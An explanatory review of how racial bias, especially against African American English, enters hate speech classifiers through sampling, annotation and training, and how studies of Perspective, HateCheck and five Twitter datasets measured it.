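# Racial bias in hate speech classifiers: measuring it in training labels, in model predictions and in generated text

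## How hate speech classifiers are built and how bias in them is measured

A hate speech classifier is a model that assigns a text to a class such as hateful, offensive or neither. Social media companies use these models to find posts that break their rules, because users write more than any staff could read. Many researchers use the terms "toxicity" or "abusive language" instead of hate speech and draw the boundaries differently, but the method is much the same. People label thousands of example texts, and a statistical model learns to predict the labels.

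Since 2019 researchers have reported that hate speech classifiers flag harmless posts in African American English (AAE) more often than other harmless posts. AAE is a variety of English with its own grammar, pronunciation and vocabulary, spoken by millions of people in the United States. It is common among Black Americans, though many use it only in some settings or not at all, and some of its speakers are not Black. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (Blodgett and O'Connor, 2017) gives this tweet as an example: "Bored af den my phone finna die!!!" The writer is bored and their phone is about to run out of battery. "Den" is "then", spelled the way many AAE speakers pronounce it, and "finna", from "fixing to", means "about to". "Af" is internet slang for emphasis.

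### Speech by a group and speech about a group

A classifier that flags the tweet about the phone penalises the person who wrote it. The tweet mentions no group, so the problem is how the classifier treats speech *by* a group, and a test that only varies the names of groups would not detect it.

A classifier can wrongly flag harmless speech about a group or miss hateful speech about it. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, built a classifier from tweets and examined its errors. It wrongly flagged a tweet by a gay man who was pleased to see an openly queer actor in a lead role. It also labeled as inoffensive a tweet that denied everyone but Anglo-Saxon Protestants the right to be alive in the United States, apparently because the tweet contained no slur.

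False alarms and missed attacks also behave differently in current language models. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that the model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people, against at most 3.6% for any other group. When the comparison held the wording fixed, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of the 13 false alarms came from friendly uses of reclaimed slurs, a type of test item that exists only for some groups. Gaps in missed attacks remained under the same control. The reclaimed slurs also show that text about a group and text by its members overlap in practice, since a sentence containing one both names the group and is typical of its members' speech.

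Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) argue in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that over-flagging and missed attacks both happen because systems judge vocabulary when they should judge what a message does. That is plausible, but as they acknowledge, most of the evidence for the two errors comes from different populations, with over-flagging studied in English dialects and missed attacks in languages with little training data.

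Bias in generated text is a separate problem. A language model may portray one racial group less favourably than another when it completes sentences about them. Researchers score this with measures such as regard, which is how positively or negatively a text makes a group appear.

### From a pile of tweets to a moderation decision

The dataset of Davidson and colleagues is a good one to follow through the process, because many later studies reuse it.

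Researchers first have to choose which texts to label. Abuse is rare. Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, put it at between 0.1% and 3% of tweets, depending on the type. A random sample of 10,000 tweets would therefore contain between 10 and 300 examples of a given type, so researchers search for abuse instead, usually with keywords. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025), in *Web(er) of Hate*, surveyed 135 hate speech datasets and found that 73 relied on keyword searches. Davidson and colleagues started from Hatebase, a list of terms that internet users had identified as hateful, and drew about 25,000 tweets containing at least one of them. Annotators labelled only 5% of these tweets as hate speech.

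*Sampling bias* is skew that enters at this stage, before labelling. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, note that AAE is over-represented in the 2017 data because some Hatebase terms associated with AAE speakers were more frequent on Twitter than other terms on the list. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, describe a case unrelated to dialect. In another popular dataset, many of the sexist tweets were about women as football commentators. A classifier trained on it flagged 70% of a new sample of tweets mentioning football or sport, although at most about 5% of the sample was abusive. A classifier can likewise learn to treat AAE words as signs of abuse if they appear mainly in offensive tweets in its training data.

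Filters can also remove AAE. Founta and colleagues drew seven-eighths of their tweets at random, which avoids much of the keyword problem, but they discarded any tweet that Twitter's language detector did not classify as English. Blodgett and O'Connor had tested that detector's output from 2013 and found that, among tweets of five words or fewer, it recognised 54% of those in Black-aligned language as English, against 74% of those in white-aligned language. The gap almost vanished in longer tweets. Another widely used tool classified the tweet about the phone as Danish, with more than 99.9% confidence. If Twitter's detector still had trouble with short AAE tweets in 2017, the filter removed harmless ones before any annotator saw them.

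Annotators then assign each text to a class. Davidson and colleagues used crowdworkers, at least three per tweet, gave them a definition of hate speech, and told them that an offensive word does not by itself make a tweet hate speech. Some still seem to have skimmed for offensive words, since they marked as hateful a tweet that criticized the Washington Redskins' name as racist. Annotators of tweets usually see only the text, not its author or the surrounding conversation, and one who does not know AAE may mistake a friendly greeting for an insult. Such systematic error is called *annotation bias*, and it needs a different remedy from sampling bias. Adding random everyday AAE tweets to a dataset helps if the original sample had too few harmless ones, but it makes the bias worse if annotators mark the new tweets as offensive too.

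Most projects then combine the labels into one per text, commonly by majority vote, which can override the judgment of annotators who know AAE. Suppose that one annotator in ten knows the dialect and that texts are assigned at random. Those who know it would form a majority in 2.8% of three-person panels and 0.9% of five-person panels, so adding more people from the same pool makes their judgment less likely to prevail. Real data show a similar but weaker pattern. Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021), in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets*, measured how well individual annotators agreed with the majority label on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. White annotators averaged 0.42 and Black annotators 0.37. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the task was judging sentiment, not hate speech.

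Training fits a classifier to the annotators' labels. Davidson and colleagues used logistic regression, which gives each word or short phrase a weight for each class, adds up the weights of those in a tweet and converts the sums into probabilities. A word that appears mostly in tweets labelled offensive receives a high weight for that class even if the annotators misread those tweets, because the algorithm cannot detect their mistakes. A good overall score can also hide errors in one class. This classifier scored 0.90 on a common summary of accuracy, but only 44% of the tweets it classified as hate speech had been given that label by annotators. More complex neural networks take account of context, but they are also fitted to the labels. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that their findings on dialect held in preliminary experiments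 whichever type of classifier they used.

Many classifiers give each post a score between 0 and 1, and a person has to set the threshold above which a post counts as harmful. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that the openly available model toxic-bert scored texts in African American English (AAE) 1.8 times as high on average as texts in Standard American English. At that ratio, if a harmless post scored 0.30, an AAE version of it would score 0.54. A threshold of 0.7 would leave both up, but a threshold of 0.5 would remove only the AAE version, even though the same rule applies to everyone. Raising the threshold keeps more harmless AAE posts up, but the system then also misses more of the abuse aimed at AAE speakers.

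Platforms may delete a flagged post, hide it or send it to a human reviewer. Classifier scores and moderation decisions can also be used to build new datasets. Wang and colleagues found seven datasets whose makers selected texts by the scores of existing models, in some cases Perspective, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. Most of the very large datasets, with millions of entries, pair comments with the host platform's moderation decisions. Google will close Perspective at the end of 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but people will go on using datasets selected with its scores.

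### Estimating dialect from words and census data

Researchers need many texts sorted by dialect to compare how a classifier treats AAE and other English. Twitter users rarely state their race, and sorting millions of tweets by hand is impractical. Most early studies therefore relied on a statistical estimator from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016).

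They began with public tweets from 2013 that included the sender's coordinates. After removing retweets, advertising-like messages and accounts with 1,000 or more followers, they had 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users. They matched each tweet to its census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 people, and looked up the shares of residents who were white, Black, Hispanic and Asian. They then averaged each share over a user's tweets, which gave four numbers describing the places the user tweets from.

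The model then learns four vocabularies, one for each census category. It assumes that every word in a tweet comes from one of the four, and it repeatedly reassigns each word with a probability that follows this rule, leaving out small smoothing terms:

probability of category *k* ∝ (share of *k*'s words that are this word) × (number of the tweet's other words now in *k* + 10 × share of *k* around the author)

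When a word is used mostly in Black neighbourhoods, the model comes to place it in the Black-aligned vocabulary, along with words that often appear near it. The factor of 10 determines how strongly the census data influence the model. Since the tweets average a little over nine words, neighbourhood and wording carry roughly equal weight during training, so a writer in a mostly Black area can still produce a tweet that the model counts as white-aligned.

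For a new tweet, the estimator starts with equal odds for the four categories and uses only the tweet's words, not its location. Its output is roughly the share of those words that it attributes to each vocabulary. Later studies treat the AAE share as the probability that the tweet is in AAE, commonly with a cut-off of 0.8.

Blodgett and colleagues checked the result against what linguists know about AAE. One marker of the dialect is habitual "be", which describes something that happens regularly, as in "I be tripping bruh". It was about 12 times as frequent in the Black-aligned tweets as in the white-aligned ones, so the estimator does detect the dialect. It is a less reliable indicator of race, because the census figures describe an area, and the person tweeting there may differ from most of its residents. In tweets by survey participants who had stated their race, Sap and colleagues found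 that the estimated probability of AAE correlated with being African American at only 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect match. The low correlation is less surprising given how many tweets by Black authors contain no dialect features, but it means that a gap between dialects does not measure the gap between Black and white users. Blodgett and O'Connor hesitated even to call the two sets of tweets "AAE" and "Standard American English", because strictly the model captures only language that correlates with demographics.

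### Flag rates, false positives and labels that are wrong

Two measures recur in this literature. The *flag rate* of a group is the share of all its texts that the classifier assigns to a harmful class:

flag rate = flagged texts ÷ all texts

The *false positive rate* looks only at texts that carry a harmless label:

false positive rate = flagged texts labelled harmless ÷ all texts labelled harmless

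Researchers can compute the flag rate on millions of tweets because it requires no labels for the texts under test. But a gap in flag rates between two sets of tweets might reflect a real difference in how often they are offensive, or in how often they contain particular keywords. Sap and colleagues say they assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, and that checking this would take a deep understanding of each community's norms.

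The false positive rate avoids that problem because it is calculated only on text labelled harmless. But it doesn't count missed attacks, so a system that flags nothing in a dialect has a perfect false positive rate there. In tests across eleven languages, Sabadin and colleagues found that comparing false positives alone can give the best fairness score to the language a system handles worst. The false positive rate also depends on the accuracy of the labels.

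Suppose, for example, that a dataset has 1,000 tweets in AAE and 1,000 in white-aligned English, with 100 offensive tweets in each set. Annotators label the white-aligned tweets correctly but wrongly mark 180 of the 900 harmless AAE tweets as offensive. A classifier then learns to reproduce every label.

| | AAE | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly offensive | 100 | 100 |
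| Labelled offensive, and flagged | 280 | 100 |
| Flag rate | 28% | 10% |
| False positive rate against the labels | 0 of 720 = 0% | 0 of 900 = 0% |
| True false positive rate | 180 of 900 = 20% | 0 of 900 = 0% |

The classifier flags one in five harmless tweets in African American English (AAE), but a test that uses the labels as the correct answers doesn't count these as errors, because the labels are wrong too. The classifier therefore gets a perfect score and appears to treat both dialects alike.

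Testing against these labels can even lead a developer to choose the biased classifier over a better one. Suppose a second classifier flags exactly the 100 truly offensive tweets in each set. Measured against the labels, it seems to miss 180 of the 280 "offensive" AAE tweets, a failure rate of 64%, and its accuracy on AAE is 82%, compared with 100% for the first classifier.

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) studies the same problem in tools that predict whether a defendant will offend again. The records show only new arrests, and police may arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, so a tool that looks fair as a predictor of arrests can be unfair as a predictor of crimes. The paper examines how far the actual error rate could lie from the measured one for a given amount of error in the labels. A similar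 calculation works for hate speech classifiers. Let *h* be the number of texts labelled harmless, *f* the number of those that the classifier flags, and *m* the number of harmless texts that annotators wrongly marked as offensive. If annotators never mark an offensive text as harmless, the actual false positive rate must lie between *f* ÷ (*h* + *m*) and (*f* + *m*) ÷ (*h* + *m*). For the AAE tweets in the example, this range is 0% to 20%, and a classifier that copies the labels has a rate of 20%.

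Mathematical corrections that force error rates to be equal have the same problem if they use the same labels. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that when annotators err more often on one group than on another, a classifier can meet such a constraint on the recorded labels but violate it on the correct ones. In the example, the correction would change nothing because both measured rates are already zero.

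The flag rates of 28% and 10% differ between the dialects, but they don't show whether the tweets or the labels are responsible. Finding out requires better labels, and one way to get them is to ask people who know the dialect. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) does this for emotion detection, using the judgments of African American annotators fluent in AAE as its standard. SpanEmo, a popular emotion classifier, found anger in 60% of the AAE tweets that these annotators had labeled as not angry, compared with 25% for general American English.

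## Testing classifiers with identity words: Google's Perspective

One way to avoid relying on unreliable labels is to write test sentences whose correct label nobody would dispute. "I am a gay man" is harmless, so a classifier that scores it as toxic has made an error, whatever its annotators thought. Jigsaw used this method in an early test of social bias, after its own models had scored that sentence as toxic.

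Jigsaw launched Perspective, a free service that scores the toxicity of text, in 2017. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) traces its origins to a collaboration with Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia. Publishers including the New York Times built Perspective into their comment sections, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. In September 2017, Fortune reported that Perspective rated "I am a gay black woman" as toxic but gave "I am a man" a very low toxicity score.

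### Template sentences and their metrics

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) studied the problem in neural networks they had trained themselves, not in the live service. They trained the networks on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which people had labelled as toxic or not. To test the networks, they wrote template sentences and filled the blanks with 51 identity words, including "gay", "black", "muslim", "elderly" and "canadian". Some templates were harmless, such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and others were toxic, such as "I hate all ___". The test set contained 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic.

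The templates are the same for every identity word, so an unbiased classifier should have the same error rates for all of them. Two of the metrics add up the differences between each word's error rate and the rate on the whole test set. FPR is the false positive rate on the whole test set, and FPR*ₜ* is the rate on sentences containing the word *t*. FNR and FNR*ₜ* are the corresponding shares of toxic sentences that the classifier misses.

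false positive equality difference = sum over all words *t* of |FPR − FPR*ₜ*|

false negative equality difference = sum over all words *t* of |FNR − FNR*ₜ*|

Both metrics depend on the threshold for calling a text toxic. Many websites use the raw scores instead, for example to decide which comments a moderator sees first, so the team also wanted a metric without a threshold. They started from the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Computing the AUC separately for each word would hide the bias, because adding the same amount to the score of every sentence containing "gay" doesn't change how those sentences rank against each other. For *pinned AUC*, the team therefore mixed the sentences for one word with an equal number drawn from the whole test set and computed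 the AUC on the mixture.

pinned AUC equality difference = sum over all words *t* of |AUC − pinned AUC*ₜ*|

The false positive difference for the original models was 74.13. Each of the 51 words can add at most 1 to a single model's score, so this figure is presumably the total for the team's ten training runs. If so, the false positive rate for a typical word differed from the overall rate by roughly 15 percentage points.

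### Too many toxic examples, or too many toxic labels

Dixon and colleagues traced the errors to the mix of training examples. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the team's test sample, about 58% of the comments containing "gay" were labeled toxic. A model can lower its training error by treating such a word as a sign of toxicity.

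As a remedy, the team added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles containing the over-represented words to the training data. They assumed these passages were harmless, and when they checked 1,000 of them, 99.5% were. They balanced the additions by length because toxic comments tend to be short. As a control, they trained other models with 4,620 randomly chosen Wikipedia passages.

| Models | AUC on ordinary comments | False positive difference | False negative difference | Pinned AUC difference |
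|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 74.13 | 36.73 | 6.37 |
| Harmless identity passages added | 0.959 | 52.94 | 30.73 | 4.07 |
| Random passages added | 0.957 | 77.72 | 36.91 | 6.84 |

Extra text alone did not help in the control, so this is good evidence that the mix of examples matters. The remedy barely reduced general accuracy, but more than two-thirds of the false positive difference remained.

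The experiment assumes that the labels are correct. The 3% figure is based on comments that annotators had labelled toxic. If they had wrongly labelled some harmless comments about gay people, those mistakes would have raised the figure, and the remedy would have diluted them with new text but left them in the training data. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw audited its raters' labels for accuracy before users reported the false positives, but only a second audit found the preponderance of toxic labels on comments with identity terms. An audit catches only the errors that the auditors can recognise. When a reporter asked about racial bias in Perspective, a Jigsaw representative did not say where its annotators came from, according to Fortune (2019). Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotators' instructions were also looser than the public definition of toxicity.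 The definition required a comment to be rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion, but the instructions allowed a toxic label if either condition held.

The diagnosis fits race less well than sexual orientation. "Black" appeared in 0.7% of toxic comments and 0.6% of all comments, so about 11% of comments containing the word would be toxic, which is close to the average. The word also names a colour, so harmless comments about cars or cats may mask a higher rate of abuse in comments about people. Dixon and colleagues listed "white" and "black" as a problem for later work.

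### Metrics for real comments

Pinned AUC depends on the make-up of the test set. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias* by deleting half of the harmless test sentences containing "gay". The score for the first version of Perspective rose from 0.87 to 0.91, which suggested less bias even though the model had not changed. The metric would therefore be misleading for real comments, where the share of toxic text differs between groups.

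The replacement, which Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) set out in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, compares texts that mention a group with all the others, called the background:

- Subgroup AUC ranks toxic against harmless texts that all mention the group. A low value means that the classifier cannot tell them apart.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) ranks toxic background texts against harmless texts that mention the group. A low value points to false positives.
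- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) ranks harmless background texts against toxic texts that mention the group. A low value points to missed attacks.

On the template sentences, the first version of Perspective had a BPSN AUC of 0.43 for "homosexual", meaning that a harmless sentence with that word scored as more toxic than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. In the sixth version, for which Jigsaw had added harmless examples, the AUC was 0.91 for "homosexual" and 0.84 for "gay", up from 0.43 and 0.57.

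For "black" it was already 0.99, which looks like a clean result. A finer metric shows otherwise. The *average equality gap* compares two texts with the same correct label, one from the background and one that mentions the group:

average equality gap = ½ − probability that the background text scores higher

A gap of zero means no shift in either direction. For harmless sentences with "black", the gap was 0.26 in the first version and 0.32 in the sixth, so such a sentence scored higher than a harmless background sentence 76% and 82% of the time, respectively. The shift was too small to push these sentences above the toxic ones, and with a well-chosen threshold they would not have been flagged. But a moderator who read comments from the highest score down would still have seen them earlier than other harmless sentences.

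The team then used 1.8 million real comments labelled for toxicity, 450,000 of which were also labelled for the groups they mentioned. They found more bias there than in the templates, and Black people were among the groups for which scores were most skewed towards toxicity. On short comments, the sixth version did better than the first for most groups, but not for Black or Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless examples. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed little. These results depend on crowdworkers' labels. Borkan and colleagues mention annotators' prejudices as a possible source of bias, but they treat the labels as reliable when calculating their metrics.

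### What changing one word can show

The correct label of a template sentence does not depend on crowdworkers' judgment. Templates also isolate the cause of a difference in score, because when two sentences differ in a single word, that word must be responsible. This is harder with real comments, since those that mention Black people also differ from others in topic, length and tone.

When changing one word changes the score, it isn't always clear which property of the person or group it names caused the change. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) swapped names instead of identity words and reported a toxicity score of 0.90 for "I hate Justin Timberlake" and 0.69 for "I hate Rihanna". The two singers differ in race, but also in gender and in whatever the training comments contained about them.

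Dialect is harder to test this way because the templates are in standard English and AAE has no single word to put in the gap. Rewriting the tweet about the dying phone in standard English changes its spelling, vocabulary and grammar all at once.

The few dozen templates also do not resemble the posts that people write. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) proposed a standard information sheet for machine learning models and used Perspective as an example. In the sheet for Perspective, the paper warns that the synthetic sentences cover only a small set of very specific comments. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) still cites AUCs of 0.96 to 1.0 on these sentences, for every English identity word, as a sign that Perspective was unbiased across groups.

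### Reclaimed slurs in HateCheck

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) had already provided evidence against that reading. It extended the approach to 29 kinds of sentence, chosen from earlier research and interviews with staff at organisations that deal with online hate. Some are hateful and others only look hateful, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", quotations of hate by people condemning it, and slurs that members of the targeted group use among themselves. Five annotators checked every sentence. The team dropped those on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with others from the same templates, which left 3,728 sentences.

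They tested two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja, and two versions of the language model BERT, one trained on tweets collected by Davidson and colleagues and the other on tweets collected by Founta and colleagues. On 81 harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, the BERT models correctly classified 39.5% and 33.3% as non-hateful, Perspective 28.4% and SiftNinja 18.5%. SiftNinja did worst on these sentences even though it flagged little else, missing 91% of the hateful sentences.

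When only the name of the group varied, Perspective was about equally accurate for all seven groups in the suite, including Black people, with accuracies between 79.6% and 80.8%. Yet it flagged all 19 harmless sentences containing the reclaimed form of the n-word, which some Black speakers use in friendly conversation. The BERT model trained on Davidson and colleagues' tweets got 17 of the 19 right, but that may partly reflect the scoring. Röttger and colleagues merged the "offensive" and "neither" classes into one non-hateful class, so a harmless sentence that the model classified as offensive would still count as correct.

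### Eleven languages and two kinds of error

In October 2026 Sabadin and colleagues tested five openly available systems on HateCheck and on *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten more languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of those languages have no direct equivalents. The systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three *guard models*, which are language models trained to screen users' requests to other language models. The team measured how often each system flagged harmless look-alikes and how often it missed implicit hate, meaning hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults.

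| | Harmless flagged, English | Harmless flagged, Hindi | Implicit hate missed, English | Implicit hate missed, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7% | 0.0% | 60.7% | 100.0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 57.7% | 42.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard, small | 41.3% | 22.7% | 15.0% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 26.2% | 19.9% | 8.6% | 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 56.7% | 0.7% | 40.0% |

The Hindi sentences are in Latin letters, as in much informal writing online, but the word list's Hindi entries are in the Devanagari script, so it matched nothing and raised no false alarms. All three guard models also flagged fewer harmless sentences in Hindi than in any other language, but they missed the most hate in Hindi. Counting only false positives would suggest that they treated Hindi speakers best. For the large Qwen3Guard model, false positive rates differed across the eleven languages by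 no more than chance would produce, but rates of missed hate differed by up to 68.6 percentage points. The language itself was not the obstacle, since native speakers had little trouble with the same Hindi sentences and the toxicity classifier missed relatively few of the hateful ones.

Hand-written sentences can have disputed labels too. Native-speaking annotators labeled as hateful 55% of the French sentences that were meant to resemble hate speech but be harmless. The guard models were also tested on a task they were not designed for, and some systems may have been trained on HateCheck, which has been public for years. The study did not compare AAE with other English, although the small guard model flagged 52% of the English sentences with reclaimed slurs.

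All three authors have ties to Tuteliq AB, which sells systems for detecting harmful behaviour online. Sabadin founded and runs the company, Harding is a co-founder and Kingston is an adviser. They disclose an interest in their argument that moderation should judge behaviour instead of vocabulary. They did not test any Tuteliq product, and they released their code. The contrast between the two kinds of error does not depend on that argument.

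### The end of Perspective

Perspective was still running in early December 2026, its last month of service. According to its closing notice, it stopped accepting requests from new users after February, and Jigsaw offers no help moving to another tool.

Perspective's results were already hard to compare over time, because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing version histories. Hartmann and colleagues cite a re-run of a widely used collection of text snippets in which a later version rated 49% fewer of them toxic. HateCheck's figures therefore describe Perspective in December 2020 and may not hold for later versions. To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will still be able to analyse those scores, but they will not be able to submit new pairs of sentences and compare the results.

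The archive also cannot show why Perspective flagged AAE disproportionately. Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were, and Hartmann and colleagues note that outsiders cannot establish whether the cause was the annotators, their instructions or the choice of texts. They have asked Jigsaw to release the annotation guidelines and the model versions before the service closes.

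## Comparing five Twitter datasets on Black-aligned and white-aligned tweets

Unlike Jigsaw, academic researchers usually describe their annotators and how they chose their texts. In 2019 Davidson and colleagues trained a classifier on each of five public Twitter datasets, then ran all five classifiers on two large sets of tweets, one in Black-aligned language and one in white-aligned language. In almost every harmful class, the classifiers flagged the Black-aligned tweets more often. But nobody had labelled these tweets as hateful or harmless, so the gap alone does not prove that the classifiers were wrong.

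### The datasets and their annotators

The team used every available set of English tweets labelled for abuse. Waseem and Hovy (2016) sorted tweets into racism, sexism and neither. Most of the tweets they labelled racist attack Muslims, and a single author wrote 90% of them, according to Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) in *Lost in Moderation*. Most of the sexist ones come from arguments about an Australian television show. Waseem (2016) then asked feminist and anti-racism activists to relabel some of these tweets and label others from the same collection, assuming that activists know the subject better. Golbeck and colleagues (2017) searched for phrases linked to several kinds of bigotry, including anti-Black racism, and recorded only whether a tweet was harassment.

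The other two datasets come from Davidson and colleagues (2017) and from Founta and colleagues. Tweets in the first are labeled hate speech, offensive or neither, and tweets in the second are labeled hateful, abusive, spam or normal.

| Dataset | How the researchers found tweets | Who labelled them | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, 2016 | 17 terms they considered hateful | The authors, with an outside check | 16,849 |
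| Waseem, 2016 | Same collection | Activists | 6,909 |
| Davidson, 2017 | Hatebase terms | Crowdworkers in the US | 24,783 |
| Golbeck, 2017 | Ten keywords and phrases | The authors | 20,360 |
| Founta, 2018 | Mostly at random, plus negative tweets with Hatebase terms | Crowdworkers, 48% of them in Venezuela | 91,951 |

### The classifiers and the test

All five classifiers use logistic regression on words and phrases of up to three words. The team chose this simple method because they expected any bias to come from the data, and because more advanced models start from word representations that may be biased themselves. The classifiers were not very accurate on the rarer classes. When the one trained on the 2017 Davidson data labeled a new tweet as hate speech, the annotators had given it the same label only 32% of the time.

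The team applied Blodgett and colleagues' dialect estimator to whole users instead of single tweets. They kept users whose tweets averaged at least 80% Black-aligned or at least 80% white-aligned language, with no more than 10% for the Hispanic and Asian categories combined. This gave them 1.1 million Black-aligned tweets and 14.5 million white-aligned ones.

For each harmful class, they tested the hypothesis that both sets have the same flag rate:

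P(class | Black-aligned tweet) = P(class | white-aligned tweet)

They used a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the same data. They drew 1,000 tweets at random from each set, recorded the share that the classifier put in a given class, and repeated this 1,000 times. Then they averaged the shares for each set and compared the two averages with a t-test. With a million draws from each set, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the ratio of the two averages is more informative than the p-value.

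To check whether the gaps merely reflected how often each group uses certain words, the team repeated the comparison on two sets of tweets, each containing a particular word. One word was the reclaimed form of the n-word, which appeared in 2.25% of the Black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones. The other was "bitch", which appeared in 1.7% and 0.5%, respectively.

| Training data and class | Black-aligned flagged | White-aligned flagged | Ratio, all tweets | Ratio, n-word | Ratio, "bitch" |
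|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy: racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Waseem and Hovy: sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Waseem: sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Davidson, 2017: hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Davidson, 2017: offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Golbeck: harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Founta: hateful | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
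| Founta: abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

The ratio of 0.5 for racism comes from a classifier that labelled only one to three tweets in a thousand as racist. Its training examples of racism were mainly attacks on Muslims, so it detected little racism in either set. The classifier trained on Founta and colleagues' data also labelled Black-aligned tweets as spam 1.9 times as often as white-aligned ones. Spam has little to do with hostility, so the disparities are unlikely to be due only to annotators mistaking AAE for aggression.

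Most gaps shrank when every tweet contained the same word, and some reversed. The classifier trained on the 2017 Davidson data labeled 64.5% of the white-aligned tweets with the n-word as hate speech, against 57.8% of the Black-aligned ones. The team had expected a higher rate for white-aligned tweets, since the word is more likely to be hostile when a white person uses it. But the classifier also labeled more than half of the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech, although African Americans typically use this form of the word innocuously.

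In one case, the ratio between the Black-aligned and white-aligned rates grew from 1.8 to 2.7. The classifier trained on Founta and colleagues' data labeled 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets with "bitch" hateful, compared with 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. It labeled nearly all the others abusive, so in total it flagged more than 99% of both sets. The classifier trained on the 2017 Davidson data also flagged about 99% or more of the tweets with either word. A platform that removed both harmful classes would have deleted nearly all these tweets from both groups. Dialect would affect the outcome only if the platform punished hate speech more severely, for example by suspending the account. Small differences between rare classes deserve little weight here, because some of the published shares for mutually exclusive classes add up to slightly more than 100%.

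### Could the tweets themselves differ?

Davidson and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out a real difference in how often the two sets of tweets are abusive. If there was any difference in racist hate speech, they expected the white-aligned tweets to contain more of it, because white people often direct such speech at African Americans. That argument is reasonable for hate speech, but it does not help much with "offensive language", which in the 2017 data includes a lot of ordinary swearing. The team had no expectation either way for sexism.

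The second experiment gives a better answer, but it covers only two words. The classifier trained on the 2017 Davidson data put 22.2% of all Black-aligned tweets in one of its two harmful classes, compared with 8.4% of white-aligned tweets, a gap of 13.8 percentage points. Even if the classifier flagged every tweet containing the n-word or "bitch", those tweets would explain only about a quarter of the gap. Other swear words could explain part of the rest, and the team did not examine which words the classifiers relied on.

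The dialect estimator may also exaggerate the gap. It identifies Black-aligned language partly by words such as the n-word, which the classifiers treat as signs of abuse. If two people write in the same dialect but one uses the n-word more often, the estimator is more likely to count that person as Black-aligned, and the classifier is more likely to flag that person's tweets. The Black-aligned set would then contain more such words than AAE speakers use on average. The team acknowledge this and say that a firmer test would need tweets with reliable labels for both abuse and the author's race.

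People disagree about what the labels should be, so better labels would not settle everything. Waseem and colleagues (2018) criticised the 2017 dataset for letting annotators label the reclaimed n-word offensive, since it is so common among AAE speakers. Davidson and colleagues accept that a system should not penalise African Americans for using the word, but they ask what should happen when a white user says it to a Black user. A classifier that uses only the text cannot distinguish the two cases.

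### Keywords or annotators

Any bias in the classifiers could come from the choice of tweets or from the labels. Selecting tweets by Hatebase keywords gave the 2017 dataset a disproportionate number of AAE tweets, all containing a listed term, and annotators labelled 77% of the whole dataset offensive. A classifier could therefore learn to associate an AAE word such as "finna" with the offensive class even if every label were correct. It would learn the same association from a balanced sample if annotators had misread friendly AAE tweets as insults, so flag rates can't distinguish between the two causes.

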